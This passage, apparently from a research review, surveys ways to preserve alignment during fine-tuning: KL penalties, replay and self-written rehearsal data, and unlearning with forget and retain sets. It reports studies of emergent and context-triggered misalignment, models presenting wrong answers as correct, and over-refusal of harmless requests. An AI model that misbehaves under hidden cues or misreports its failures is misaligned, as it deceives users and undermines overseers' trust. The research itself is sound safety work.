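Interleaving keeps the customer's examples unchanged and adds others. Adding random examples from a general set of harmless requests and answers prevented most of the misalignment, but larger amounts made the model less coherent. With 50% extra data, 26% of its general answers were incoherent.

Kaczér and colleagues therefore looked for examples that would do the most good. They trained several misaligned models on domains other than the customer's, and scored each candidate example by

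(L_mis − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε),

where L_mis is the average loss per token under the misaligned models, L_aligned is the loss under the aligned model, and ε is a small constant that keeps very low losses from distorting the ranking. An answer with a loss of 1.0 under the aligned model and 1.5 under the misaligned ones scores about 0.5. A high score marks an answer that an aligned model finds natural and a misaligned one does not. Many of the top examples were refusals, and training on these made the model's ordinary answers less coherent, so a keyword filter removed them.

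The selected examples did better than random ones on both misalignment and coherence, and Kaczér and colleagues consider adding them the best defense overall. They also worked against insecure code when the misaligned models used for scoring had been trained only on medical, legal and security advice. But adding 5% selected examples was less effective on the 32-billion-parameter model, where 4.5% of general answers were still misaligned, compared with 2.8% under the KL penalty. Adding 50% lowered misalignment to 0.3%.

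In the third version, the original aligned model wrote new answers to randomly chosen prompts from the same general set. This prevented about as much misalignment as the random examples did and led to fewer incoherent answers. On the larger model, 1.8% of general answers were incoherent with self-written examples, compared with 7.4% with random ones. Selecting prompts for how well they prevent misalignment, then having the original model answer them, might work better than either method alone.

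Training on such answers is itself a kind of KL penalty. If p is the aligned model and q the model in training, the average loss on answers sampled from p is

E[−ln q(y)] = H(p) + KL(p‖q),

where H(p), the entropy of p, does not depend on q. Lowering this loss lowers the forward KL by the same amount. The important difference from Kaczér and colleagues' KL penalty is where the comparison takes place. Their penalty compares the models on the customer's prompts, while self-written examples compare them on other prompts, where the customer didn't ask for any change.

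### Measuring KL on alignment prompts

A developer can also compute the penalty on prompts chosen to represent alignment. The loss is then the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the new task plus β times the average KL(new‖original) on the alignment prompts. Training on the new task can freely change the answers to medical questions, and the penalty grows only if answers to the alignment prompts change too. Luo and colleagues' bound on forgetting implies that the penalty should be computed on the old behavior's prompts, as it is here.

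One group of researchers tested this on Qwen3-8B, again with harmful medical advice. They wanted the model to give bad medical advice but behave well elsewhere. To preserve its good behavior, they limited themselves to about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, less than a quarter of the amount of task data, because developers rarely have examples for every situation that matters. They counted an answer as aligned only if it scored at least 80 out of 100, and the original model's answers never scored below that.

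Of seven ways to use the alignment examples, the KL penalty gave the best trade-off between the medical task and good behavior elsewhere. It beat more elaborate methods that constrained the model's activations or removed the part of each update that conflicted with the alignment data. Simply mixing the examples into the training data did not prevent broad misalignment unless they were given so much weight that the model lost much of what it had learned from the medical data.

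Mixing did worse here than in Kaczér and colleagues' tests, perhaps because the 300 answers came from an existing dataset rather than from Qwen3-8B. Some were good only compared with a worse alternative, and fine-tuning taught the model to imitate them. The KL penalty used the same prompts but trained the model to match the original model's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than a single written answer.

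The protection may not extend far beyond the chosen prompts. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a small model, Gemma-2b-it, on problems about greatest common divisors. Users in the training data sometimes proposed answers, which were always right, so the model learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. Examples of correcting users about capital cities did not stop this on the divisor problems, but alignment examples about divisors did. A developer who anchors on alignment prompts therefore has to guess which behavior the new training will disturb.

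### After the penalty ends

An anchor applied during one training run may not protect the model in the next. Kaczér and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Soligo and colleagues, *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, which found that a KL penalty suppressed emergent misalignment but that it came back after minimal training without the penalty. According to Kaczér and colleagues, the paper attributes this to general misalignment being more stable and requiring a smaller change to the weights than misalignment in one domain. A penalty can keep the misalignment narrow, but once the penalty is removed, further training on the same bad data makes the misalignment general. The company with the API would therefore have to apply the penalty in every later run, which it can't do if the customer has the weights.

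Misalignment can also return while a defense is still in place. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) identified a small set of internal features that control the misaligned behavior and kept training from strengthening them. This cut emergent misalignment by up to 95% across six domains without hurting performance on the new task, but the misalignment returned with prolonged training, apparently through other features or layers.

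### Misbehavior tied to a context

A model that passes general tests may still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad training data. Dubiński and colleagues call this *conditional misalignment* and showed it by fine-tuning models on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. GPT-4.1 wrote the harmless chat answers, so when the team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 itself, the good examples were its own. These made up 80% of one mixture, far more than the 5% in Kaczér and colleagues' tests, but the model still gave misaligned answers 31.2% of the time when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. Without that system prompt, the rate stayed below 2.1% in every mixture containing up to 90% insecure code.

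The cue that triggers misaligned answers can be a topic as well as a format. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest safe dishes without fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, matched the original model's.

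Good data helped more when it came after the bad data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 harmless chat examples. Its rate of misaligned answers with the coding prompt fell to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without the prompt. In a test of inoculation prompting, GPT-4.1 learned insecure code under a prompt that called the model malicious and evil. It later gave misaligned answers even under prompts that called it direct and honest, which had no such effect on the original model.

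These results complicate Kaczér and colleagues' second criterion. A model that gives bad medical advice only on medical questions has learned what the customer taught it. But when users brought up the sea, the fish-recipe model misbehaved in ways that its recipes never showed. Kaczér and colleagues' general questions contain no medical or legal cues that would reveal a similar pattern. Dubiński and colleagues did not test KL penalties, so it is unknown whether these leave conditional misalignment behind.

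### Ordinary tasks change alignment too

Most customers fine-tune on harmless data. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on mathematics or programming and tested 15 aspects of alignment, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, flattery and willingness to be shut down. Supervised fine-tuning moved the scores by 5.0 percentage points on average, and reinforcement learning moved them by 1.5. Of the 60 average changes after supervised fine-tuning, 28 were improvements, 30 were declines and 2 were zero.

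A KL penalty reduced both the improvements and the declines. On two of the models, its strongest setting lowered the average change from 4.7 to 2.3 points and the number of measures that clearly shifted from 32 to 13 of 112. This kept the models closer to their earlier behavior, but how much it improved alignment depends on which changes the penalty undid. Elcock and colleagues are less hopeful about early stopping than *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* is, because some of this drift had already appeared by the time the models learned their task.

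### Does a model keep admitting its failures?

In reinforcement learning, a reward for correct answers does not specify what a model should do when it fails. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a puzzle where the model combines four numbers into an expression that equals a target. Supervised fine-tuning first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to admit failed attempts, which it did 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning then rewarded only correct solutions, with no KL penalty.

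Twenty runs of the same recipe ended with similar skill, solving between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but their rates of admitting failure ranged from 26% to 90%. Very small differences could produce this spread. When Feng and colleagues changed only how the computer divided each batch of data, which affects only rounding, the rate ranged from 19% to 85%.

They then added a penalty for departing from the starting model, applied only to wrong answers in the correct format. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation of the admission rate across runs fell from 19 points to 9. Slower learning accounts for part of this, since an equally skilled unanchored model had a standard deviation of 14. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation fell from 28 points to 9 over 19 pairs of runs. The next table, which uses a separate classification of the responses, shows how failed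 attempts ended on average, with the range across runs in brackets.

| Model | Admits failure | Claims success | Ends without comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, no anchor | 69% (37–91%) | 18% | 14% |
| 1.5B, anchored | 72% (49–83%) | 18% | 10% |
| 7B, no anchor | 52% (4–94%) | 27% | 21% |
| 7B, anchored | 84% (71–97%) | 14% | 2% |

Anchoring's effect on the main task differed between the two models. It lowered the smaller model's success on the number puzzle and reduced its score by about 8 points on a second task, finding the shortest path through a network. The larger model's success rate on the puzzle was 7 points higher with the anchor than without it. Feng and colleagues tested the larger model on only one task, and they do not conclude that anchoring stops hurting main-task performance as models get larger.

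Anchoring just the part of the response where the admission would appear had no detectable effect. Anchoring only the failed reasoning before it roughly halved the spread but lowered the puzzle-solving rate by about 6 points. The anchor may interfere with learning because the model has to change that same reasoning to solve more puzzles. Feng and colleagues also continued training from ten partly trained models that had been anchored so far, with the anchor either on or off. Keeping it on cut the later spread by more than half, so the earlier anchoring had not permanently settled the behavior.

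A developer who knows in advance which behavior to protect, and can score it reliably, can instead reward admissions directly. The reward has to start while the model still produces some admissions, because in Feng and colleagues' coding experiments a reward could not bring them back after they had vanished from the model's samples. An anchor doesn't require the developer to specify which behaviors to protect, but it holds the model to its existing habits, including bad ones. For example, the smaller model presented a wrong answer as correct in 18% of its failures, with or without the anchor.

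## Can a model write its own replay data?

In Kaczér and colleagues' tests, the aligned model could write good answers for interleaving, but people supplied the prompts. Developers often have no representative prompts because the company that trained the model never released its data. The model then has to write both the prompts and the answers, and replay can directly rehearse only the behaviors that appear in what it writes.

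### Replaying real data

Storage costs and privacy limit how much old training data a developer can keep for replay, so Guo and colleagues see choosing a small but representative sample as a central problem.

InstructGPT's developers used replay to reduce what they called an "alignment tax", the loss of skills such as reading comprehension and French-to-English translation during reinforcement learning. As *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes, they added one term to the KL-penalized objective:

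γ × E[ln π(x)],

where x is a passage of pretraining text and γ sets the strength of the replay. This greatly reduced the losses and barely changed how often labelers preferred the model's answers.

Replay can also help with the new task. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports Kotha and Liang's finding that mixing in general pretraining text made the new task's data up to 2.06 times as effective. The choice of replay text matters too. In tests for *Thomson* (2026), a project to continue training large language models, replacing a public replay mixture with a curated one raised average coding scores by 5.4 points and accuracy on medical research questions by 7.2 points.

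### From random noise to generated examples

In 1995, Robins described *pseudorehearsal*, which needs no stored data. The old network receives made-up inputs, and its outputs become the training targets. Random noise works as input when the task is only to pair simple binary patterns. In *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay* (2017), Shin, Lee and colleagues found that random noise did nothing to prevent forgetting in networks that classify images of digits.

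Their alternative was to train a second network, the generator, to imitate the old images. While the classifier learns a new task, it minimizes

r × (loss on new images with their true labels) + (1 − r) × (loss on generated images with the old classifier's labels),

where r sets the importance of the new task. In one test, five classifiers learned handwritten digits in a chain. The first used real images, and each later one learned only from its predecessor's generated images and labels. Accuracy fell only from 98.81% to 98.56%. The method depends on the generator, however, and it lost some old knowledge on photographs of house numbers.

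Shin and colleagues also improved Learning without Forgetting by comparing the old and new networks on generated images resembling those from the old task, rather than on images from the new task. The network then kept most of what it would otherwise have lost.

A language model can write both the prompts and the answers in its own replay data. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal* (2024) shows the original model a few demonstrations and has it write similar examples, including the answers. The method then refines the answers and selects which examples to replay. The demonstrations must still come from the old data or be written by hand.

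### Text from an empty prompt

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave a model only the marker that opens a document, with no demonstrations, and let it write whatever came next. Even a chat model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, wrote text like its pretraining data, such as the opening of a medical paper or a Python program. Sampling this way avoids having to find prompts that cover everything the model knows.

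They then fine-tuned the model to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. A KL penalty on the self-written text almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. The same penalty worked equally well on another model's public pretraining data. But when the model was trained to imitate that public text, it forgot more than with no replay. This is probably because imitation teaches an unfamiliar style, while the KL penalty only trains the model to keep its old predictions.

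Replay also requires the model to have spare capacity. Marek and colleagues found that a model with 6 million parameters, pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, could not improve at Spanish without getting worse at English, while a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter could.

Training a model on its own text can remove abilities without lowering its benchmark scores. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models only on text the models themselves had generated from an empty prompt. In Pythia models, benchmark scores stayed the same or rose, while the ability to reproduce memorized passages word for word fell by over 95%. That loss is welcome if the passages are private. Alemohammad and colleagues describe self-generated text as concentrated on what is most probable under the model.

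### Rebuilding missing safety data

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model more willing to help with harmful requests. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, found that training Llama 3 on grade-school math raised its rate of harmful answers on one safety test from 10.5% to 22.9%. Replaying its original safety data might prevent this, but Meta has not released that data. GR-SAP has the aligned model write a substitute:

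1. A prompt in the model's chat format asks it to write safety-related requests.
2. The model answers each request in a separate step.
3. Filters remove requests that are unusually predictable or unpredictable, near-duplicates, and requests unrelated to safety.
4. A separate safety classifier flags unsafe answers, and revised answers that refuse the request replace them.
5. The resulting examples make up 10% of the fine-tuning data. Where there are enough, half of them come from the flagged cases.

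Fang and colleagues compared this with two public safety datasets, Aegis and Beavertails. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over four safety tests and five fine-tuning tasks. OLMo 2 is the only one of the four models whose original safety data is public.

| Safety data mixed in | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95% | 6.28% | 16.41% | 45.54% |
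| Aegis | 2.53% | 3.62% | 11.78% | 12.81% |
| Beavertails | 14.01% | 31.60% | 42.21% | 43.42% |
| Original data | 0.60% | – | – | – |
| GR-SAP | 0.50% | 0.58% | 10.70% | 13.68% |

GR-SAP did about as well as the original data on OLMo 2 and beat both public datasets on every model except Mistral, where Aegis was slightly better. Accuracy on the new tasks usually changed by less than one percentage point. Mistral was again the exception, with accuracy falling from 82.4% to 73.1% on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, and from 56.9% to 52.7% on medical questions.

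Revising the flagged answers produced most of the benefit on Llama 3. With the raw self-written data, its harmful rate was 5.91%, barely below the 6.28% with no safety data. Removing the flagged examples lowered the rate to 4.99%, and revising them lowered it to 0.58%. Llama 3's unaided answers therefore made poor safety data, and the improvement came from a classifier that applied a separate standard of safety. OLMo 2, which was much safer to begin with, did nearly as well with raw data, at 0.55%. Such a classifier checks only an answer's content, so it could miss subtler traits carried by generated text.

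The classifier's standard is also debatable. In one answer that Fang and colleagues present as a failure, Llama 3 agreed to describe a murder scene for a crime novel. Many people would consider that request harmless, and a model that learns to refuse it may become less useful without becoming safer.

### What the theory assumes

Fang and colleagues support the method with a standard identity for KL divergence:

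KL(original data‖generated data) = KL(original prompts‖generated prompts) + E[KL(original answers‖model's answers)],

where the average is over the original prompts. If both terms are small, the generated data is a good substitute. A further theorem, adapted from earlier work, bounds the loss of safety by these mismatches plus a term that shrinks as the share of replay grows.

The evidence that the terms are small is weak. For the prompts, Fang and colleagues rely on MAUVE, which scores the similarity between collections of text from 0 to 1. On OLMo 2, the generated prompts scored 0.455 against the originals, compared with an average of 0.293 for public datasets. The generated prompts were the best substitute tested, but their score does not show that the KL divergence is small. For the answers, Fang and colleagues assume that a capable model has learned its safety training almost perfectly,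 yet their classifier flagged some of the model's answers. The identity also describes the model's own answers before any revision.

The generated prompts could have a serious gap even if the KL divergence is small. Suppose 1% of the original prompts concern one kind of danger, and the model writes such a prompt only once in a million. If everything else matches, the divergence is only about 0.08, but a set of 10,000 generated prompts will probably contain no example of that danger.

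More replay also did not always help. When Fang and colleagues raised the share of replay data from 10% to 30% while training Llama 3 on grade-school math, the rate of harmful answers on one test rose from 0.86% to 8.07%. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so it neither rules out this result nor predicts it.

### Copying good answers or keeping old ones

*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) measured how often its models refused harmless requests, which Fang and colleagues did not. It also separated two effects of replay: *exposure*, which trains the model to reproduce supplied answers, and *distillation*, which trains it to match the original model's scores for each possible next token. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested each alone, both together, and neither.

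The replay examples came from a public dataset, so this was not a test of self-written data. Of the 500 examples, 350 were harmful requests with refusals and 150 were harmless requests with helpful answers. Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B learned to complete code, summarize German news and answer science questions, one task after another, with the same 500 examples mixed into each task. The table gives averages over three task orders. The two right-hand columns use harmless requests that sound dangerous, and OR-Bench-hard is the more difficult set.

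| Model and training | Complies with harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests (XSTest) | Refuses harmless requests (OR-Bench-hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| Mistral, no replay | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Mistral, exposure | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| Mistral, distillation | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| Mistral, both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama, original | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
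| Llama, no replay | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| Llama, exposure | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
| Llama, distillation | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| Llama, both | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

Distillation kept both models close to where they started, including their flaws. Mistral still complied with nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three-quarters of the harder harmless ones. Fine-tuning without replay had nearly eliminated those refusals in Llama but made it much less safe, and distillation reversed both changes. Exposure made both models safer than the originals but much more likely to refuse harmless requests.

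The effects of exposure and distillation were not additive. On Mistral, exposure cut harmful compliance by 68.6 points without distillation and by 39.6 points with it. In two task orders on Mistral, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests lowered refusals on OR-Bench-hard by 11 to 15 points and raised harmful compliance by 1 to 6 points. All four methods scored similarly on the new tasks, so those scores would not have shown these differences.

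Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also compared each model's *refusal direction* with the original model's. This direction is the difference between a model's average internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts. On Mistral, the similarity was 0.976 after distillation, 0.718 after exposure and 0.737 after training without replay, where 1 means the same direction. Exposure changed the direction more than distillation did but produced a safer model. Training without replay produced the least safe model. Similarity to the original model's internal representation was therefore no better a guide to safety than similarity to its outputs.

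On Llama, removing the refusal direction from the activations eliminated 71% of refusals after distillation but only 6% after exposure. Llama may have learned to refuse through a different mechanism during exposure, or the direction may have been easier to find in another layer. The test used only one layer per model and 60 prompts, which is too little to tell which explanation is right.

### When the model writes the questions too

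Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, tested whether self-written replay data protects abilities that the data does not cover. They gave a frozen copy of the model short descriptions of four skills, taken from tests of general knowledge, grade-school math, everyday situations and reading. For each skill, the copy wrote multiple-choice questions and chose the answers. A program checked the format, but nobody checked whether the answers were correct.

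The model then trained on these questions and 1,024 medical exam questions. The next table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on four other tests not used in the replay.

| Qwen3 model | No replay | Real replay | Self-written replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −6.01 | −2.00 | +0.61 |
| 1.7B | −4.38 | −1.27 | +0.31 |
| 4B | −3.50 | −1.25 | +0.76 |

Self-written replay did better than real examples of the same four skills. This fits the hypothesis that unlikely text causes forgetting, although the experiment does not isolate that cause. The number of skills replayed also mattered. When the 4-billion-parameter model learned to classify opinions instead, it lost an average of 3.99 points with one skill replayed, close to the 4.34 points it lost without replay. With all four skills replayed, it gained 1.07 points.

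These averages don't show how many answers went from right to wrong. In the medical experiment, the same 4-billion-parameter model lost 4.0% of its earlier correct answers on the four other tests, even though average accuracy rose. The smallest model lost about 11%.

The question format that Cho and colleagues used excludes many abilities. Every generated item had four options and one correct letter, so the replay contained no essays, working programs or long conversations. Cho and colleagues point out that recognizing correct code is different from writing code that passes tests, but they do not list the abilities that a model omits when it writes its own questions.

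People also chose the four skills. When the models had to pick the two most useful skills for the medical task, the largest model kept 95.7% of its earlier correct answers, compared with 92.9% for a random pair. The smaller models chose no better than chance.

In a pilot, the 1.7-billion-parameter model also proposed new skills to rehearse. Accuracy fell on the medical questions and on all four other tests, including a drop from 78.3% to 19.5% on arithmetic word problems. Part of the arithmetic drop was a formatting failure, since responses without a readable final answer rose from 92 to 303 out of 512. But accuracy among the readable answers also fell, from about 95% to 48%. The pilot was a single run with no comparison, so it does not show that the proposed skills caused the damage.

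### Rare behavior in a finite sample

A sample of a model's output contains mostly what the model does often. Suppose a model shows some valuable behavior in 1 of every 10,000 responses, such as noticing that a question about a headache describes a possible stroke. The chance that it appears at least once in 1,000 independent samples is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,000 = 0.095,

or about 10%. Nine times out of ten, the replay data has no example of it. Raising the chance to 95% would take about 30,000 samples. An error that the model makes 5% of the time, by contrast, appears about 50 times in 1,000 samples, and unless something corrects it, training rehearses it every time. Generated replay can therefore let rare good behavior disappear while it reinforces common mistakes. A retain set that a model writes for unlearning has the same weakness.

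A behavior missing from the sample won't necessarily disappear, because replay can protect related skills, as Cho and colleagues' results show. Matching the old model's full probabilities also helps when the behavior is a rare answer to a common prompt, because the comparison includes tokens the model did not sample. This matching gives no direct protection when the prompt itself is too rare to appear in the sample.

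Developers can estimate how much is missing from a sample with Good–Turing estimation, which *Forking* (2026) mentions in a discussion of rare events in language. The method divides the number of outcomes seen exactly once by the total number of samples. If 80 of 1,000 samples are each the only one of their kind, about 8% of the model's output belongs to kinds that the sample missed. The estimate does not identify those kinds, and it depends on how developers sort the samples into kinds.

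Targeted generation covers rare cases more efficiently than a larger random sample. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) started with a list of safety-related patterns in a model's internal activations, generated examples for each pattern, and checked that the examples activated it. This covered 99.74% of the list. With the same budget, sampling from an existing safety dataset made slow progress on the rarer patterns, and generating safety examples at random missed a substantial share. The 99.74% figure applies only to patterns already on the list.

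## How does unlearning decide what to keep, and why does removed knowledge return?

Replay data only has to cover what a model should keep, but unlearning also needs examples of what the model should lose and a boundary between the two. For example, a developer might want a model that can teach immunology but can't help anyone make a virus more contagious. Nobody can list every fact on each side of that boundary, so developers approximate it with two sets of examples, a forget set and a retain set. For the retain set, the standard is usually the model's own earlier behavior.

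### The two-part loss

Most methods minimize a sum of two averages, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, write as

E_forget[L_forget] + α × E_retain[L_retain].

The first average runs over the forget set and the second over the retain set, and α sets the weight of the second.

The simplest forget loss is ln π(x), the log-probability of a forget text x. Minimizing it reverses ordinary training, so researchers call the method *gradient ascent*. The loss has no lower limit, and training can keep pushing it down until the model no longer writes sense. *Negative preference optimization* (NPO) is gentler. It treats the forget text as the rejected answer in DPO and minimizes

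−(2/β) × ln σ(−β × ln(π(x)/π_ref(x))),

where π_ref is the model before unlearning. As in DPO, the push weakens as the model moves away from π_ref.

NPO therefore uses the earlier model even to measure how much the new one has forgotten. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *CALIBURN* that this is a weak guide, because the loss starts out the same for every text, so NPO at first gives as much weight to something the model barely knew as to something it had memorized. Their loss replaces π_ref with one minus the model's current probability. At β = 1, a token with probability 0.99 then gets 99 times the weight of a token with probability 0.01.

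The retain loss usually takes one of three forms:

- The ordinary training loss, −ln π(x), on retain texts. Here the texts are the standard, and the earlier model plays no part.
- The KL divergence between the original and new models' next-token probabilities on retain texts. Papers differ on which model comes first.
- The squared distance between the two models' internal activations on retain texts, at a chosen layer.

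In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) removed the third kind from their method to test how much it matters. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell from 56.6% to 26.8%, about what random guessing would give.

### Knowledge on the wrong side of the line

A retain set of general text protects general knowledge much better than it protects knowledge closely related to the target. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed cybersecurity knowledge from a Mistral model, using Wikipedia articles as the retain set. With one method, accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 41.5% to 23.9%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 57.4%. But accuracy on MMLU's computer security questions fell from 66.0% to 33.7%. Whether that counts as damage is partly a matter of opinion, since some of what a defender knows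 is also useful to an attacker, and the choice of forget and retain sets did not settle the question in advance.

The damage unlearning does to other abilities can also depend on what else is in the prompt. Ling and colleagues studied RMU, a method that pushes a model's activations on hazardous text toward a random target while keeping its activations on retain text close to their original values. On a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, RMU lowered MMLU accuracy only from 58.1% to 56.5%. When a hazardous question came before each harmless MMLU question, accuracy fell from 55.9% to 29.5%. In one example, the model could say that chlorophyll makes plants green, but after a preface that mentioned biosecurity it answered "This is a saaaa". The scrambled activations for the preface were still in the context when the model processed the question.

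*RA²* instead pulls activations on forget text toward the nearest of 5,000 stored activations from retain text, so that later layers receive activations they can use. When a hazardous question came first, accuracy was 42.2%, much higher than RMU's but still well below the original model's. Accuracy on hazardous biology questions was similar for the two methods, at 29.8% for *RA²* and 28.6% for RMU.

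The weight of the retain term matters most near the boundary between removed and kept knowledge, where developers seldom test. When Ling and colleagues cut the weight from 260 to 80, MMLU accuracy fell by about one point, but accuracy after a hazardous question fell from 43.0% to 29.3%.

The opposite mistake is to preserve knowledge that should be removed. A KL term on a retain text trains the model to keep its earlier predictions on that text, so if the text explains how a toxin works, the term helps preserve that explanation. This kind of overlap exists in MUSE, a benchmark for removing copyrighted text. One of its forget sets is the Harry Potter novels, and the matching retain set comes from a fan wiki about them. A model trained only on the wiki scores 28.9 on questions about the novels, compared with 59.4 for a model trained on both. That is acceptable in a copyright case, where the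 owner objects to copying the books, but similar retention would be a failure if the goal were to remove knowledge of nerve agents.

Hazardous knowledge also survives when neither set mentions it. *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami et al., 2026) examined the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous questions that comes with its own forget texts. Those texts contained a keyword from the correct answer for only 46.1% of the questions. Hu and colleagues then read five of the matches and found that only one of those texts taught anything relevant. In another, the matching keyword was "special". They estimate that the forget texts cover 10–15% of the questions, though five examples are too few to support a reliable percentage.

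### Forget sets and retain sets written by the model

Zhu and colleagues note that having experts curate a good forget set can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. They instead had a language model write one, given only the name of a field. It listed 10 subfields, wrote 800 bullet points for readers from elementary school to PhD level, and expanded each into five textbook chapters. The 20,000 longest sentences became the forget set.

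The set of texts generated by GPT-4o-mini worked about as well as the expert set in some cases and much worse in others. RMU lowered Mistral's accuracy on hazardous biology from 67.5% to 30.9% with either set, although the generated one did more damage to general abilities. Llama 3's accuracy fell from 71.0% to 27.8% with the expert set but only to 49.2% with the generated one. Zhu and colleagues also had each model write the text for its own unlearning, using a different method. Mistral's text worked at least as well as GPT-4o-mini's, but Llama 3's text on biosecurity worked less well.

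Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal and Release*, argue that a forget set should reflect what the model itself knows, because outside data can miss some of that knowledge and include things the model never learned. They search for prompts that make the model produce relevant, varied text, train a small add-on to the weights on that text, and subtract the add-on. On prompts likely to provoke toxic text, Llama 3's rate of toxic output fell from 36.5% to 4.8%, compared with 8.7% when the subtracted add-on was trained on outside data. Their version also added a second add-on trained on retain data, so the self-written text may not explain the whole difference.

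In both papers, only the forget set comes from a model. Zhu and colleagues took their retain set from Wikipedia, and Xie and colleagues assume that public text is sufficient. A developer could also sample the retain set from the model. Marek and colleagues did something similar for ordinary fine-tuning, applying a KL penalty to text the model generated from an empty prompt.

A retain set sampled from the model would tend to miss rare behavior, like any sample of the model's output. It could also contain the knowledge the developer wants to remove, because the model still has that knowledge when it generates the set. The retain term would then preserve it. Filtering it out requires deciding what is hazardous, which is the boundary problem again.

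### SHRED: a retain signal inside the forget text

Hu and colleagues do without a retain set. Most of the words in a forget text are ordinary. In "Rajeev Majumdar was born on June 9, 1951", a sentence about an invented author from the TOFU benchmark, only the name and the date are specific to him. A model that has memorized the sentence tends to be slightly less sure of such words than of the grammar around them. SHRED uses this difference in four steps:

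1. The original model reads each forget text, and a program records its next-token probabilities at every position.
2. The program marks the half of the positions where the actual next token had the lowest probability. It skips the question or the opening words, where a low probability may only mean that the model has too little context.
3. At each marked position, it sets the probability of the actual token to zero and rescales the rest. At the others, it leaves the original probabilities unchanged.
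4. Training moves the model toward these targets at all positions, using forward KL over the likeliest tokens.

Suppose the original model gives "June" a probability of 0.90, "March" 0.04, "August" 0.03 and everything else 0.03. The target gives "June" zero, "March" 0.40, "August" 0.30 and the rest 0.30. The alternatives keep their old proportions, so the original model remains the reference even where the method removes something. Korbak and colleagues use the same kind of target for a model that must never swear. When paraphrases must be removed too, a second version of SHRED also removes the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability.

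The unmarked positions seem to act as an anchor, since marking every position gave a worse trade-off between forgetting and general ability than marking 50% to 75% of them. On MUSE's news articles, the overlap between the model's continuations and the real text fell from 58.4 to 20.2, close to the 20.8 of a model that was never trained on the articles.

However, SHRED compares the models only on forget texts, and the unlearned model did worse on other material it should have kept. Its score on questions about the news articles it should remember fell from 55.2 to 38.9. On TOFU, the probability it gave to correct answers about the authors it should remember fell from 0.99 to 0.74. But for questions about real authors, the probability of a correct answer rose from 0.07 to 0.25. Hu and colleagues think the earlier training on invented authors had crowded this knowledge out.

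The forgetting can also be incomplete. The SHRED model gave Majumdar's date of birth as March 25, 1951. Hu and colleagues count the date as forgotten, but the year is correct.

Knowledge can also come back if someone retrains the model on a little of the forgotten material. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned several unlearned models on 40 of TOFU's 400 forgotten answers and measured the average probability of the correct answers. It rose by 0.15 for SHRED, 0.47 for NPO and 0.67 for RMU. It rose by only 0.05 for a model that had never learned the answers, so most of the increase in the unlearned models came from knowledge that unlearning had not removed. Unlike relearning, compressing the model can bring knowledge back without deliberate effort or any of the forgotten data.

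### How rounding undoes a small change

People who run language models on modest hardware often *quantize* them, which means rounding each weight to one of a few allowed values so that it takes less memory. In a common scheme, the gap between allowed values is

Δ = (largest weight in the block) / 2^(N−1),

where N is the number of bits per weight. All weights within half a gap of an allowed value round to it, so each value has a bucket Δ wide.

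If the largest weight is 0.8, the buckets are 0.8/8 = 0.1 wide at 4 bits and 0.8/128 = 0.00625 wide at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.234 to 0.241. At 4 bits, both values round to 0.2 and the change disappears. At 8 bits, 0.234 rounds to 0.23125 and 0.241 rounds to 0.24375, so the change survives.

Zhang and colleagues argue that when unlearning makes only small changes, most of the weights round to the same values as they did before unlearning. The rounded unlearned model is then nearly the same as the rounded original, which still has the knowledge.

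They tested this on MUSE's novels and news articles. They ran gradient ascent and NPO, each with an ordinary retain loss, a KL retain loss or no retain loss, and then rounded the resulting models' weights. The table shows results for the novels. "Verbatim" is the overlap between the model's continuation of a passage and the real text, and "retained" is the score on questions about the fan wiki.

| Model | Verbatim, full precision | Verbatim, 4 bits | Retained, full precision | Retained, 4 bits |
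|---|---|---|---|---|
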